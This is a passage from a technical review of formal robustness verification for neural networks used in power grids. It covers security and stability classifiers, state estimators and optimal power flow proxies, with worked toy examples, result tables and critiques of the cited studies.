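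Engineers train both kinds of network mainly on simulated cases. For a classifier, they draw thousands of combinations of load and generation and label each one by running the conventional assessment. Depending on the task, the label covers N-1 security, small-signal stability (whether small oscillations die out) or transient stability (whether the generators stay in step after a fault). Stiasny and colleagues point out that random draws mostly land far from the security boundary and add little information. Engineers therefore also use directed walks, which use gradient descent to move an operating point step by step towards the boundary.

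Neural state estimators are attractive in distribution grids, which carry power from substations to customers. These grids often have too few real-time sensors for the readings to determine the voltages, but a neural network can still learn which voltages usually accompany a given set of readings.

### The first verified classifiers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied their mixed-integer method to N-1 security and small-signal stability on grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses. The method determines exactly whether the label stays the same throughout a given region of inputs, and exactly how small a change can alter the label at a given point. On the 9-bus grid, they proved that the label is "safe" throughout a box of inputs. On the 14-bus grid, they identified a point where tiny changes produced a false alarm.

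A search for dangerous errors has to start from insecure points. The toy network correctly returns "insecure" for flows of 0.8 on line 1-2 and 1.3 on line 1-3. At ε = 0.1, a verifier finds the point (0.7, 1.2), where the score is 0.1 and the network returns "secure". If these are the real flows, line 1-3 is still overloaded, so the network has missed an insecure state.

IEEE Power & Energy Magazine recommends adding such points to the training data with the correct label, retraining, and repeating until the network is robust enough. Suppose that retraining gives the toy network a third ReLU, so that its score becomes s − 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1). The score at (0.7, 1.2) is now −0.3, which is correct, but at (0.7, 1.05) it is 0.15, so the network still misses a 5% overload that another round would have to find. Every round needs new simulations and new certificates, and there is no guarantee that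 the procedure will ever find every adversarial example. Stiasny and colleagues automated part of this loop by using the network's predictions and the verifier's results to choose which cases to simulate next. They tested this on the stability margin of a planned wind power hub in the North Sea.

### Transient stability

A short circuit makes generators speed up at different rates until protection equipment disconnects the faulty element. If their rotor angles drift too far apart, the generators lose step with each other. Engineers can summarise a simulation of the event in an index:

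TSI = 100 · (360° − δ) / (360° + δ)

where δ is the largest angle between any two generators during the simulation. An angle of 90° gives an index of 60, and the index must stay above zero. The simulation takes from several seconds to tens of seconds, far longer than a network needs.

Su and Zhao trained two networks on their 500-bus grid, which has 206 loads, 51 conventional generators and 9 renewable plants. Each network has five layers and 472 inputs: the output of every generator and plant, and the active and reactive power of every load. One network estimates the index with a mean absolute error of 1.86 points. The other labels each case "stable" or "unstable" and is right 99.15% of the time. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks the second network.

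They drew 1,000 random operating points and let every input vary by up to 5%.

| Step | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | label changes | 63.4% |
| Linear relaxation | label proved constant | 29.7% |
| Splitting into cases | label proved constant | 6.5% |
| None of these | undecided | 0.4% |

Su and Zhao count this as a success rate of 99.6%, which is a fair measure of the verifier because a counterexample also settles a case. The relevant measure of robustness is the share of points with a certificate, which is 36.2%. The test checks only whether the label stays the same, so a point labelled "unstable" throughout its box counts as "safe" in their results.

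The low share does not necessarily mean that the network is poor. When Su and Zhao raised the range of variation towards 10%, attacks succeeded at almost every point, which they attribute to boxes that cross the real stability boundary, where the label should change. Determining how many of the 63.4% were errors would require simulating each changed point.

Some of the changed points may also be physically impossible. The box includes a case where every generator produces 5% more and every customer uses 5% less, so generation exceeds demand by more than 10%. Independent measurement errors could produce such inputs, but a grid cannot operate steadily in that state. A certificate for the whole box still holds for the possible points, but a counterexample from the impossible part does not show that the network would fail in real operation.

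Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a two-stage method in *Robustness Certification of Neural Networks for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*. The first stage includes the grid's physical constraints in the proof and gives a lower bound on robustness. The second stage uses optimisation to search for bad inputs and checks their actual stability, which gives an upper bound. They tested the method on the New England system, a standard test grid with ten generators, and on a real regional grid.

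Lu and colleagues also used certification to choose between networks with similar validation accuracy, picking the one with the highest certified share. This makes sense because accuracy on clean data can be a poor guide to robustness. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) compared a neural network with boosted decision trees on degraded measurements of grid faults. When classifying the type of fault, the neural network's score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) stayed above 0.95 under every disturbance tested, while the trees' score fell from 0.74 to 0.27 under heavy noise. When locating the fault, however, the trees were more robust. The paper tested selected noise levels and did not provide proofs.

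### Certificates inside preventive control

Preventive control adjusts generation before a fault occurs so that the grid would survive it. Su and Zhao include certification in this calculation. An optimiser first finds the cheapest dispatch (the set of generator outputs) for which the estimated index is at least λ. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the classifier returns "stable" for every input in a box around that dispatch. The program raises λ if the check fails and lowers it if the check succeeds, halving the step each time until the step is below 1.

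The box was much larger than in the random test, at 20% for renewable output, 8% for conventional generators and 10% for loads. Su and Zhao expected certificates to be possible here because optimised dispatches lie further from the stability boundary than random points. The cheapest dispatch without a certificate cost $19,035.60. When Su and Zhao simulated hundreds of random points in its box, the generators lost synchronism at two of them.

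| Required index λ | Optimiser converged | Verifier's answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 45 and 56.25 | yes | refuted | $19,035.60 |
| 61.88 | yes | refuted | $19,037.50 |
| 63.28 | yes | certified | $19,057.80 |
| 64.69 | yes | certified | $19,102.40 |
| 67.50 | no | certified | no valid dispatch |

The certificate therefore added $22.20 to the cost, or about 0.12%. The main change was a shift of 25.53 MW from one generator to another. It reduced the largest angle, as estimated by the formula above, from about 86° to 81°.

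This result is encouraging, but it comes from one operating point. There was also little room to adjust, since the optimiser already failed to converge at λ = 67.5. When no certified dispatch exists, Su and Zhao suggest shedding load or shrinking the box. Shrinking the box may produce a certificate, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the forecasts.

Finally, they simulated many random points in the certified box and found them all stable. They take this to show that the verifier is complete, which sampling cannot establish. The simulations do support the classifier's labels inside the box, but only weakly near the corners, because random draws almost never move all 472 inputs in the most harmful direction at once.

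### State estimation with few sensors

In *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-synchronized Distribution System*, Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023) certified the numerical outputs of networks that estimate voltage magnitudes and angles. The networks use data from micro-phasor measurement units, which record voltages and currents with precise time stamps. The researchers assumed a measurement error of up to 0.05%.

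For each simulated case, they used a mixed-integer program to compute the largest error in each estimated voltage for any measurement error up to 0.05%, and the smallest measurement error that could push an estimate past a chosen tolerance. They measured the error in each estimate from the true simulated voltage, so the bound also includes the network's own error on that case, unlike a security certificate, which does not compare the network's output with the truth.

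The smaller of the two grids was a modified 34-node test feeder with three sensors. A network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons was enough for this grid. On phase A, one of the three alternating-current phases, a voltage error of 1% required a measurement error of at least 0.82%, about 16 times the assumed limit. For ten of the 30 nodes on that phase, the program found no measurement error that could produce a 1% voltage error.

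The second grid was a real feeder in an American city. It had 766 rooftop solar units and a single sensor, at the substation end. On phase A alone, the network had to estimate voltages at 642 nodes. At each of these nodes, the certified worst-case error exceeded the largest test error by less than 0.1% of the nominal voltage. At 115 nodes, only a measurement error of at least 5.4% could cause a voltage error of 0.2%. At the other 527, the program found no measurement error large enough to cause a voltage error of that size.

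Azimian and colleagues conclude that the estimation error on this feeder will always be below 0.2%, but their evidence does not establish this, because each bound applies to one simulated case with known voltages. In operation, the true voltages are unknown, and different states can produce the same reading. Suppose the toy grid had only one meter, which showed the generator's output of 1.4. With loads of 1.0 at bus 2 and 0.4 at bus 3, line 1-2 carries 0.8. With the loads swapped, it carries 0.6. An estimator given only the 1.4 reading must give the same answer in both cases, and even the best compromise, 0.7, is wrong by 0.1 with a perfect meter. A large set of simulated cases would show how big such errors usually are, but it could not rule out a larger one.

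Azimian and colleagues took a shortcut that could also make a bound too low. For neurons that were always active or always inactive during training, they fixed the corresponding switches in the mixed-integer program to 1 or 0. This excludes every input that would put such a neuron in its other state. If the perturbation set contains an excluded input, that input might produce the largest error. Interval bounds can prove with little computation which neurons cannot change state within the set, and fixing only those neurons' switches would be safe.

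The table compares the studies that give enough detail.

| Study | Grid | Network | Radius | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 buses | four layers of 100 neurons, 80% of weights zero | 1% of each input's range | over 99% correct and stable | 22 seconds for one region check |
| Su and Zhao | 500 buses | five layers, 472 inputs | 5% | label stable for 36.2% | 0.196 seconds per case on average |
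| Azimian and colleagues | 34 nodes | two layers of 30 neurons | 0.05% | voltage error below 1% in the simulated cases | not reported |
| Azimian and colleagues | real feeder, 642 nodes on phase A | size not reported | 0.05% | voltage error below 0.2% in the simulated cases | not reported |

The results can't be used to rank the networks, because the 162-bus and 500-bus networks predict different kinds of stability and the radii differ by a factor of up to 100.

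### Verifying a finished network or training for the proof

Su and Zhao trained their classifier normally and verified it afterwards. Others changed the network to make it easier to verify, without putting a bound in the loss. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set most weights to zero. Azimian and colleagues used batch normalisation, which let them reach similar accuracy with 60 hidden neurons instead of 4,000 and removed thousands of binary variables from the mixed-integer program. *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees*, by Jalving, Eydenberg and colleagues, combines verification with networks trained using the AC power flow equations. Such networks can be accurate with a simple design and little data, which should also make them easier to verify.

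Lu and colleagues also trained on the adversarial examples that certification found. This is still adversarial training, because it corrects the network's errors on particular inputs instead of lowering a bound over the whole input set.

Training a security classifier on its computed bounds seems to be rare, though Xu and Wang (2024) list improved certifiable training among the methods of a project on power grid networks funded by the US National Science Foundation. For networks that solve optimal power flow, Giraud, Nellikath and colleagues (2025) already include worst-case violations in training. One likely reason for the difference is that a generator's limit stays the same across training cases, while a classifier's correct label changes at the security boundary, where certified training can require contradictory labels.

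### Missed insecure states

A missed insecure state can end in a blackout, while a false alarm costs only a simulation or an unnecessary change of dispatch. Let C_false and C_miss be the costs of the two errors, and p the probability that the state is insecure. Returning "secure" then has the lower expected cost only if

p < C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed insecure state costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, p has to be below about one in 10,000. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether p is that low. An accuracy of 99.15%, for example, means 85 errors in 10,000 cases, and the operator needs to know how many of them are missed instabilities.

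A certificate can be one-sided because wrongly labeling a case "secure" does more harm than wrongly labeling it "insecure". The operator accepts a "secure" label only if the verifier proves that the score stays above zero for the whole perturbation set, and sends every other case to the conventional simulation. An "insecure" label needs no certificate because the case is simulated anyway, which also saves verification time. One-sided certificates work for voltage estimates too. Azimian and colleagues compute the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate separately, then keep the worse of the two, but an operator worried about low voltage needs only the overestimate.

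Training can be one-sided too. In the earlier example with a secure point at x₁ = 0.95 and an insecure one at 1.05, symmetric certified training at ε = 0.15 gave contradictory labels to all readings between 0.90 and 1.10. If only the insecure point's prediction has to be robust, the network must return "insecure" from 0.90 to 1.20, and the only remaining conflict is at the secure point. A developer can resolve it by giving insecure examples more weight and accepting a false alarm at 0.95.

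None of this helps if the network has learned the wrong boundary. At (0.7, 1.2), the original toy network returns "secure" with a score of 0.1. With ε = 0.04, the lowest score in the square around that point is 0.02, so the label gets a valid one-sided certificate. But line 1-3 carries at least 1.16 throughout the square, so it is overloaded in every state the certificate covers.

To look for such cases, a developer can run the verifier on simulated insecure states held out from training and count how many it certifies as secure. The developer should also report the share of secure states certified as secure, because it shows how many simulations the network would save.

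## Worst-case guarantees for networks that set generator output

A classifier with a robustness proof can still label an overloaded grid as secure, because the proof covers only the label. Proofs about the physical limits themselves are possible for an OPF proxy, a neural network trained to predict the solution of an optimal power flow problem. Its outputs are numbers, such as the megawatts each generator should produce. A proof can bound how far the predicted solution could exceed each fixed limit anywhere in a whole range of loads. Proving that the outputs stay constant would be pointless, since generation has to follow the load.

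That distance is the worst-case violation. For a quantity c(x) that depends on the loads x, it is

ν = max over all x in the range of max(c(x) − upper limit, lower limit − c(x), 0)

If ν is zero, no load in the range makes the network break the limit. If ν is small but positive, the operator knows how much margin to leave. The guarantee covers the whole range of loads, so the verifier has to run only once, before the network goes into service.

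### A second generator on the toy grid

Suppose the toy grid gets a second, more expensive generator at bus 2, and that full demand is 1.5 at bus 2 and 0.6 at bus 3. (The loads of 1.0 and 0.4 used so far are two thirds of that.) If the loads are d₂ and d₃ and the new generator produces g, line 1-2 carries

(2/3)(d₂ − g) + (1/3)d₃

The cheapest dispatch runs the expensive generator only as much as it must to keep this flow at or below the rating of 1.0:

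g = ReLU(d₂ + 0.5d₃ − 1.5)

A network with a single ReLU can therefore represent the solution exactly. Suppose training arrives at 1.6 instead of 1.5. At full demand the network then sets g to 0.2 when 0.3 is needed, and line 1-2 carries 1.067, which is 0.067 above its limit. This is the worst-case violation for loads between 60% and 100% of full demand.

A verifier may report a violation larger than the true maximum. Over that range, the input of the ReLU lies between −0.52 and 0.20, so interval bounds put g between 0 and 0.2. Combining full demand with an idle second generator then gives a flow of 1.2, a violation of 0.2, although the network never leaves that generator idle at full demand. Linear relaxation needs a linear lower bound for the ReLU, and CROWN's usual rule picks one with slope 0 here, which again gives a violation of 0.2. With a slope of 1 instead, the terms in d₂ and d₃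 cancel and the bound is exactly 0.067. Adjusting the slope therefore removes the whole error here, though it did not help on the toy classifier.

### From mixed-integer programs to general verifiers

In the DC approximation, every line flow is a weighted sum of the loads and the network's outputs. Venzke, Qu, Low and Chatzivasileiadis (2020) could therefore encode an OPF proxy as a mixed-integer linear program, much as for the classifiers, and have the solver maximise the violation of a limit. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, note that this approach gave valuable diagnoses but no direct way to improve the network. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) then included the mixed-integer programs in training. This reduced worst-case violations, but it required several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step,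 and it scaled poorly to large networks.

AC power flow is even harder because it multiplies voltages by currents, which themselves depend on the voltages. The mixed-integer program then contains quadratic terms and often becomes intractable. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) studies a network that learned power flow itself rather than the cheapest dispatch. The paper notes that verification tends to be incomplete when the problem contains such products, so the verifier may finish without an exact answer.

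*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes a way to use the general verifiers from VNN-COMP instead. Grid problems often include the equations of the electrical network as additional constraints, and the paper gives a procedure for rewriting them into the standard form these verifiers accept. A program such as α,β-CROWN can then run the verification on a graphics processor.

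### Two ways to predict an AC solution

Giraud and colleagues incorporated the fast bounds into training AC-OPF proxies. They tested this on four standard grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, each with a fixed topology. The smallest grid has 7 generators and 42 loads, and the largest has 88 generators and 503 loads. For each grid they drew 55,000 load scenarios, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and kept 5,000 for testing.

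The proofs cover the same range of loads as the scenarios, but many more combinations. In the scenarios, loads tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75. In the proofs, the active and reactive parts of each load can vary independently within their ranges, which gives the 793-bus network 1,006 free inputs. The proofs therefore cover a case where half the towns are at full demand and the other half at 60%, which will rarely occur in the test data.

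Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. One, the power network, predicts the active power and voltage magnitude of every generator, and a conventional power flow solver then calculates the grid's remaining values. This is close to how operators run a grid, because generators have controls for these two quantities. If the solver converges, power balances exactly at every bus.

A verifier that uses bound propagation can't compute bounds through a power flow solver. The solver typically starts from a guess, corrects it by solving a set of linear equations, and repeats this until the remaining error is small enough. Both the equations and the number of repetitions depend on the input, but bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of operations. The verifier can therefore bound only the neural network's own predictions, which leaves line flows, reactive power and the voltages at other buses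 without a guarantee.

That leaves the guarantees that are easiest to get by other means. A clamp replaces any prediction y outside the limits by the nearest limit, and it needs only two more ReLUs:

clamped value = lower limit + ReLU(y − lower limit) − ReLU(y − upper limit)

With this extra layer, the neural network's predicted generator settings could never violate their limits, however badly it was trained. The layer does not guarantee the limits on line flows and most voltages, because these follow from the physics of the grid and are not set directly.

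The second design, the voltage network, makes these quantities accessible. It predicts the voltage at every bus as a complex number with a real part vʳ and an imaginary part vⁱ, and leaves out the solver. The rest follows from a fixed formula. Multiplying the voltages by the admittance matrix, which describes how the lines connect the buses, gives the currents iʳ and iⁱ. The active power that flows into the grid at each bus is then

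p = vʳiʳ + vⁱiⁱ

Adding the load at that bus gives the output of its generator. A similar formula gives reactive power. Giraud and colleagues used real and imaginary parts instead of magnitudes and angles to keep sines and cosines out of the calculation. The limit on each line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so the verifier can ignore the other outputs when checking it.

### Bounds in the training loss

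The ordinary loss of the voltage network measures how far its outputs are from the solved cases. It also penalises every violation of a limit, and every imbalance at a bus without a generator, that occurs on the training examples. Worst-case training adds a term:

total loss = ordinary loss + Λ · (sum, over the types of limit, of the average ν̄)

Here ν̄ is a CROWN upper bound on the worst-case violation of a limit at one generator, bus or line over the whole load range, and Λ is a weight. The limits apply to active power, reactive power, voltage and line current. There is one bound for each limit, regardless of the training examples, whereas certified training for classifiers computes a bound around every example.

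CROWN's fast version cannot directly handle two of the operations in the AC formulas, one of which is the magnitude of a complex number, √(a² + b²). Giraud and colleagues bound the magnitude above and below with simple expressions made of maxima, minima and absolute values. For a = 4 and b = 3, the true magnitude is 5 and the bounds are 4.95 and 5.24. The error is never more than about 8%.

The other operation multiplies a voltage by a current, and McCormick relaxations enclose the product between planes. The largest gap between the product and its planes is a quarter of the two ranges multiplied together. If a voltage may vary by 0.2 and a current by 1.0, the gap can reach 0.05, and halving both ranges reduces it to 0.0125. The training schedule therefore tightens the voltage and current ranges first.

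- For the first 50 epochs, training uses only the ordinary loss.
- From epoch 50, it adds the bounds on voltages and line currents.
- From epoch 300, it adds the bounds on active and reactive generator power. Every 50 epochs, the program recomputes the McCormick planes from the latest ranges.
- At epoch 500, it sets half the weights to zero, which also makes the later verification tighter.
- Training ends after 1,000 epochs.

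For the final check, they ran the full α,β-CROWN on the exact nonlinear formulas. This program can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold, so they repeatedly halved an interval to find the lowest threshold it could prove. Suppose the search starts between 0 and 8. If the program proves the violation is at most 4, the search continues between 0 and 4. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the search continues between 4 and 8. The final number is always a valid upper limit, but after a timeout it can be much too high. The time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

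### Results on 57 to 793 buses

The table shows the certified worst-case violations without and with worst-case training. The values are in per unit, where 1.0 is the nominal voltage for voltages and usually 100 MW for power in test grids like these.

| Grid | Power network: active power | Power network: generator voltage | Voltage network: active power | Voltage network: reactive power | Voltage network: line flow | Voltage network: bus voltage |
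|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 2.37 → 1.31 | 1.09 → 0.02 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 6.06 → 1.14 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 29.73 → 16.50 | 2.33 → 0.10 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 38.86 → 4.11 | 2.83 → 0.09 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

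Every certified violation fell, and on the 57-bus grid the voltage network provably never predicts an overloaded line. Giraud and colleagues report that the power network's active power violations fell by 55% or more, but their own figures show a reduction of only about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids.

The largest reductions are the least meaningful. A violation of 3,820 would be about 382,000 MW, on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values mainly to loose bounds and short time limits. Much of the fall from 3,820 to 4.66 may therefore have come from making the network easier to bound rather than from improving its behavior.

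Results on the 5,000 test scenarios support the same conclusion. With worst-case training, the voltage network's largest active power violation barely changed on three of the grids (1.21 to 1.48 on 118 buses, 3.80 to 3.70 on 300 and 0.75 to 0.76 on 793), and on 57 buses it rose from 0.10 to 0.30. Giraud and colleagues conclude that their method teaches the network the set of feasible solutions more precisely. The method may have removed bad violations at unusual loads, but readers cannot distinguish this from tighter bounds using the published numbers. Publishing each network's worst counterexample before and after worst-case training would help them do so.

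With worst-case training, the voltage network's true worst violation of an active power limit on the 118-bus grid is at least 1.48, because a test case reached that value, and is guaranteed to be at most 2.32. On the 300-bus grid, the range is much wider, from 3.70 to 17.20.

Most of the remaining violations are too large for operation. A voltage violation of 0.35 means that a bus's voltage could be outside its limit by 35% of nominal, and the whole permitted band is normally much narrower. Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound might need to be reduced further before widespread use. They suggest clamping generator output. But on the 793-bus grid, clamping a violation of 4.66 would remove up to 466 MW, which other generators would have to supply. This would change the flows, so the certificate for the lines would no longer apply.

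The averages in the loss also hide large violations at individual generators. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the voltage network's generator limits had a certified violation below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator reached 10.83%. Small reductions at many generators can lower the average as much as a large reduction at the worst one. A loss that used the maximum violation would target the worst generator directly, though it might make training harder.

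Restricting the loads helps the power network much more than the voltage network. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the load range from both ends towards 80% of nominal load, nearly all the power network's violations fell close to zero, with at most 5% of the original value remaining for active power on the 300-bus grid. The voltage network kept large certified violations even for tiny ranges. They attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that relate its outputs to the limits. For a single set of load values, one evaluation of the network gives the exact violation, so a bound that stays far above that value shows that the method is still loose.

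Worst-case training had little effect on the cost of the dispatch. Giraud and colleagues score cost on the test set as a percentage of optimality, and the power network's score did not change. The voltage network's score fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on 300 buses but rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on 793. Average violations were at most about 0.03. The 2-point drop is much smaller than the 11 to 37 points of accuracy that image classifiers lose, although the measures are hardly comparable. There is no worst-case guarantee for cost, so some loads could still produce an expensive dispatch.

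The extra term made the voltage network take longer to train. On the 793-bus grid, training time rose from 19.9 to 28.3 hours, and training for the two largest grids had to run on ordinary processors because of memory and precision requirements. The term added practically no training time for the power network.

### Power balance at single buses

The voltage network's predicted voltages imply a load at every bus that differs from the load customers actually draw, and its line and voltage certificates do not cover this mismatch. A generator can make up the difference at its own bus, but the mismatch remains at buses that have only a load.

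Errors in opposite directions cancel when loads are added up over the whole grid. On the 793-bus grid with worst-case training, the implied active load matched the real one to 98.7% in total but only to 84.9% on average at individual loads. For reactive load, the figures were 97.5% and 72.0%. Worst-case training worsened the match at individual loads, which was 89.5% for active load and 81.7% for reactive load without it. Giraud and colleagues accept a total imbalance of up to 1% and write that their networks stay within it, but by their own figures the 793-bus network does not.

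The ordinary loss includes the imbalance at single buses, but the worst-case term does not bound it, so no certificate limits it. This also weakens the other guarantees, because a certified line flow is the flow at the predicted voltages. The real grid settles at different voltages because its loads differ from those the prediction implies. On the toy grid with loads of 1.0 and 0.4, line 1-3 carries 0.6. If a network predicted voltages that implied a load of only 0.34 at bus 3, about 15% too little, the calculated flow would be 0.56. A proof that this flow stays below 0.58 would be valid for the predicted voltages, even though the line actually carries 0.6.

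The power network avoids this problem because its solver uses the real loads. But it has no certificates for line flows, and its largest overload on the 300-bus test scenarios was 1.20 with ordinary training and 1.77 with worst-case training.

Lines with very low reactance make the voltage network harder to train. With a reactance of 0.0002, an error of 0.01 in the voltage becomes an error of about 50 in the current. Giraud and colleagues plan to predict the voltages of only some buses, which should reduce both this sensitivity and the size of the network. They also plan to certify bounds on the result of a power flow solver, which would extend the guarantees to the grid's line flows and voltages under the real loads. This seems the more valuable of the two plans. They have yet to add limits that link one moment to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output.

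### The ml4acopf benchmark

Verifier developers can practise on such problems with ml4acopf, a benchmark by Haoruo Zhao and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark, which was still in use in 2026. Its networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and take 22 to 402 active and reactive loads as inputs.

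Each network has two parts. The first is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts the AC-OPF solution. The second calculates how far this prediction violates a given constraint, using squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids. Zhao and colleagues put the grid equations inside the network because the competition's specification language could not express trigonometric functions. A new version, released in 2026, handles nonlinear operations, so this workaround may become unnecessary.

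The benchmark checks four properties:

- power balance, meaning that the net power at a bus equals the sum of the flows on its lines,
- thermal limits, meaning that the flow on each line stays within its rating,
- generation limits for active and reactive power,
- limits on voltage magnitude.

This list includes power balance, which the worst-case term of Giraud and colleagues does not. However, the guarantees are local. Each check starts from one load profile with a known feasible solution and tests whether the violation can exceed a chosen tolerance as the loads vary around that profile.

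Zhao and colleagues note that these variations do not exactly follow physical laws. One likely reason is that the active and reactive parts of a load can vary independently, whereas in reality the same appliances determine both. Zhao and colleagues also chose the size of the variations and the tolerances by experiment, so that a simple gradient search would not find a violation. The tolerances were therefore set to make the questions hard enough for a competition, and they are not the margins an operator would accept.

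In VNN-COMP 2026, the benchmark had nine networks and 69 properties to check. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 62 and refuted 6, and Vibecheck proved 60 and refuted 6. NeuralSAT proved 45 and PyRAT 34. SuperSimple, which does not split into cases, proved only 17, so splitting matters a great deal for these nonlinear networks. The six refuted properties had survived the gradient search, so surviving that search does not prove that a property holds. The 62 proofs show that verifiers can handle the AC equations over small load ranges, but the loose bounds of Giraud and colleagues show that the full range is much harder.

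### Repairing the output

The alternative to proving that a network rarely strays is to correct its answer afterwards. The most thorough correction is projection, which replaces the network's dispatch ĝ by the nearest one that satisfies every limit:

minimise ‖g − ĝ‖² over all g within the limits

On the toy grid at full demand, the faulty proxy sets the second generator to 0.2. Projection changes an output only when it violates a constraint, and here it raises the setting to 0.3, the nearest value that relieves line 1-2. This removes the violation completely. Worst-case training could also remove it, but if it overshot and changed the constant from 1.6 to 1.4, the expensive generator would produce 0.1 more than necessary.

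Projecting a network's output onto the nearest permitted dispatch takes time. In the DC approximation, the projection is a quadratic optimisation problem with the same limits as the optimal power flow (OPF) problem the network is meant to replace, so it may remove most of the network's speed advantage. With the AC equations, the set of permitted dispatches is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck at a point that still violates a limit, or settle on a permitted dispatch that is not the nearest.

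A faster repair runs only a few solver steps. This usually makes violations smaller, but a fixed number of steps may not be enough, so the result still needs to be checked. Giraud and colleagues mention warm starts, in which a conventional OPF solver starts from the neural network's answer and runs to the end. A bad prediction then wastes time but does not lead to a bad dispatch, provided that the solver converges. They also mention building an optimisation step into the neural network, so that training accounts for the correction.

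The comparison of the two designs gives an idea of how much even a partial repair slows the calculation. The solver behind the power network restores the power balance but does not remove the line overloads. On 793 buses, the power network with its solver was 140 times faster than a conventional AC-OPF calculation, while the voltage network, which has no solver, was about 60,000 times faster. Restoring the balance thus used up most of the speed advantage.

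Whether a worst-case guarantee or repairing each answer is better depends on how many answers the operator needs. A dispatch program that runs every five minutes has time to repair its one answer, check it against the real loads and the current topology, and call a conventional solver if the check fails, so a worst-case guarantee adds fairly little. The guarantee is more useful when a network has to process many thousands of scenarios and there is no time to repair each answer. The two approaches can also work together, because a network with a small certified violation starts closer to a permitted dispatch and may need fewer repair steps to reach one.

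### Bounds on the optimisation problem itself

Interval bounds can also apply to OPF without a trained network. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) bounds the highest market surplus that any dispatch could achieve in a DC market with N-1 security. Market surplus is the value to customers of the power supplied, minus the cost of generating it and penalties for overloads and imbalances.

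The method expresses this surplus as a chain of operations that begins with generator output and flexible demand. Cost curves made of straight segments and penalties for overloaded lines both become ReLUs. The input ranges are the limits of each generator and each flexible load. Interval bound propagation (IBP) then gives an upper bound on the surplus of any dispatch within those limits. To include the loss of every line, the method uses a formula that updates the flows after an outage without solving the grid equations again. This made it possible to run the method on grids of up to 8,316 buses with thousands of outages. On small cases, the average gap between the upper bound and the true optimum was below 3.98%.

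The ceiling is intended to identify cases in which every possible dispatch has a negative surplus, which must be true if the ceiling itself is negative. It could also be used to judge an OPF proxy on cost, which the worst-case guarantees for limits don't cover. If a proxy's dispatch achieves a surplus of 97 under the same market rules and the ceiling is 100, the dispatch is at most 3 below the optimum. But the average gap is nearly 4%, so the ceiling would often be too high to distinguish a perfect proxy from one that falls 1% or 2% short of the optimum.

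## Certified input sets compared with real measurement errors and attacks

Every certificate described so far holds for a set of inputs that researchers chose. Its value in a control room depends on whether inputs with real errors fall inside that set. Su and Zhao note that neural networks in power grids typically take measurements or forecasts as inputs, and that attackers may falsify the measurements.

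### How large ordinary errors are

Engineers state the accuracy of a phasor measurement unit (PMU) as total vector error, the distance between the measured and true phasors divided by the length of the true one. A phasor represents the magnitude and angle of a voltage or current. The international standard IEC/IEEE 60255-118-1 allows a total vector error of up to 1% in steady state. An angle error of 0.57° is enough to reach that limit, and at 60 Hz a clock error of 27 microseconds would cause it. Azimian and colleagues assumed 0.05% because their estimator uses measurements from micro-PMUs, which are more accurate.

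Before a PMU measures the grid's voltages and currents, instrument transformers scale them down to a level it can handle, and they add their own errors. Under the IEC 61869 standard, a current transformer of the common accuracy class 0.5 may be off by up to 0.5% at its rated current and by up to 1.5% at a twentieth of it. Forecasts are much less accurate, and as a rule of thumb, day-ahead forecasts of a large grid's total load are off by a few percent, while forecasts for a single bus are often off by 10% or more.

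| Input | Approximate real error | Radius in certification studies |
|---|---|---|
| Phasor measurements | 0.05% for a micro-PMU; up to 1% for a standard PMU; 0.5% to 1.5% from a class 0.5 current transformer | 0.05% (Azimian and colleagues) |
| Metered generator output | around 1% | 1% of each input's range (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis) |
| Load forecasts | a few percent in total, often 10% or more at one bus | 5% and 10% (Su and Zhao) |
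| Forecasts for one wind or solar plant | often 10% to 20% of capacity a day ahead | 5% and 20% of the forecast output (Su and Zhao) |

The radii are mostly of the right order for ordinary errors, with some gaps. The 0.05% radius covers the error of the micro-PMU but not that of the transformers that feed it. On the 34-node feeder, the error of a class 0.5 current transformer on a lightly loaded line could exceed the 0.82% that the weakest node can tolerate. The guarantee for that node would then no longer hold, although the estimate might still be good. For wind, a radius of 20% of the forecast is too small when the forecast is low. If a 100 MW wind farm is forecast to produce 20 MW, the radius is only 4 MW.

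Azimian and colleagues point out that their bound holds for any distribution of errors, as long as each error stays within the limit. This gives a certified box a clear advantage over a statistical error estimate, since most studies assume Gaussian noise and the noise in real meters may not be Gaussian.

### The residual test

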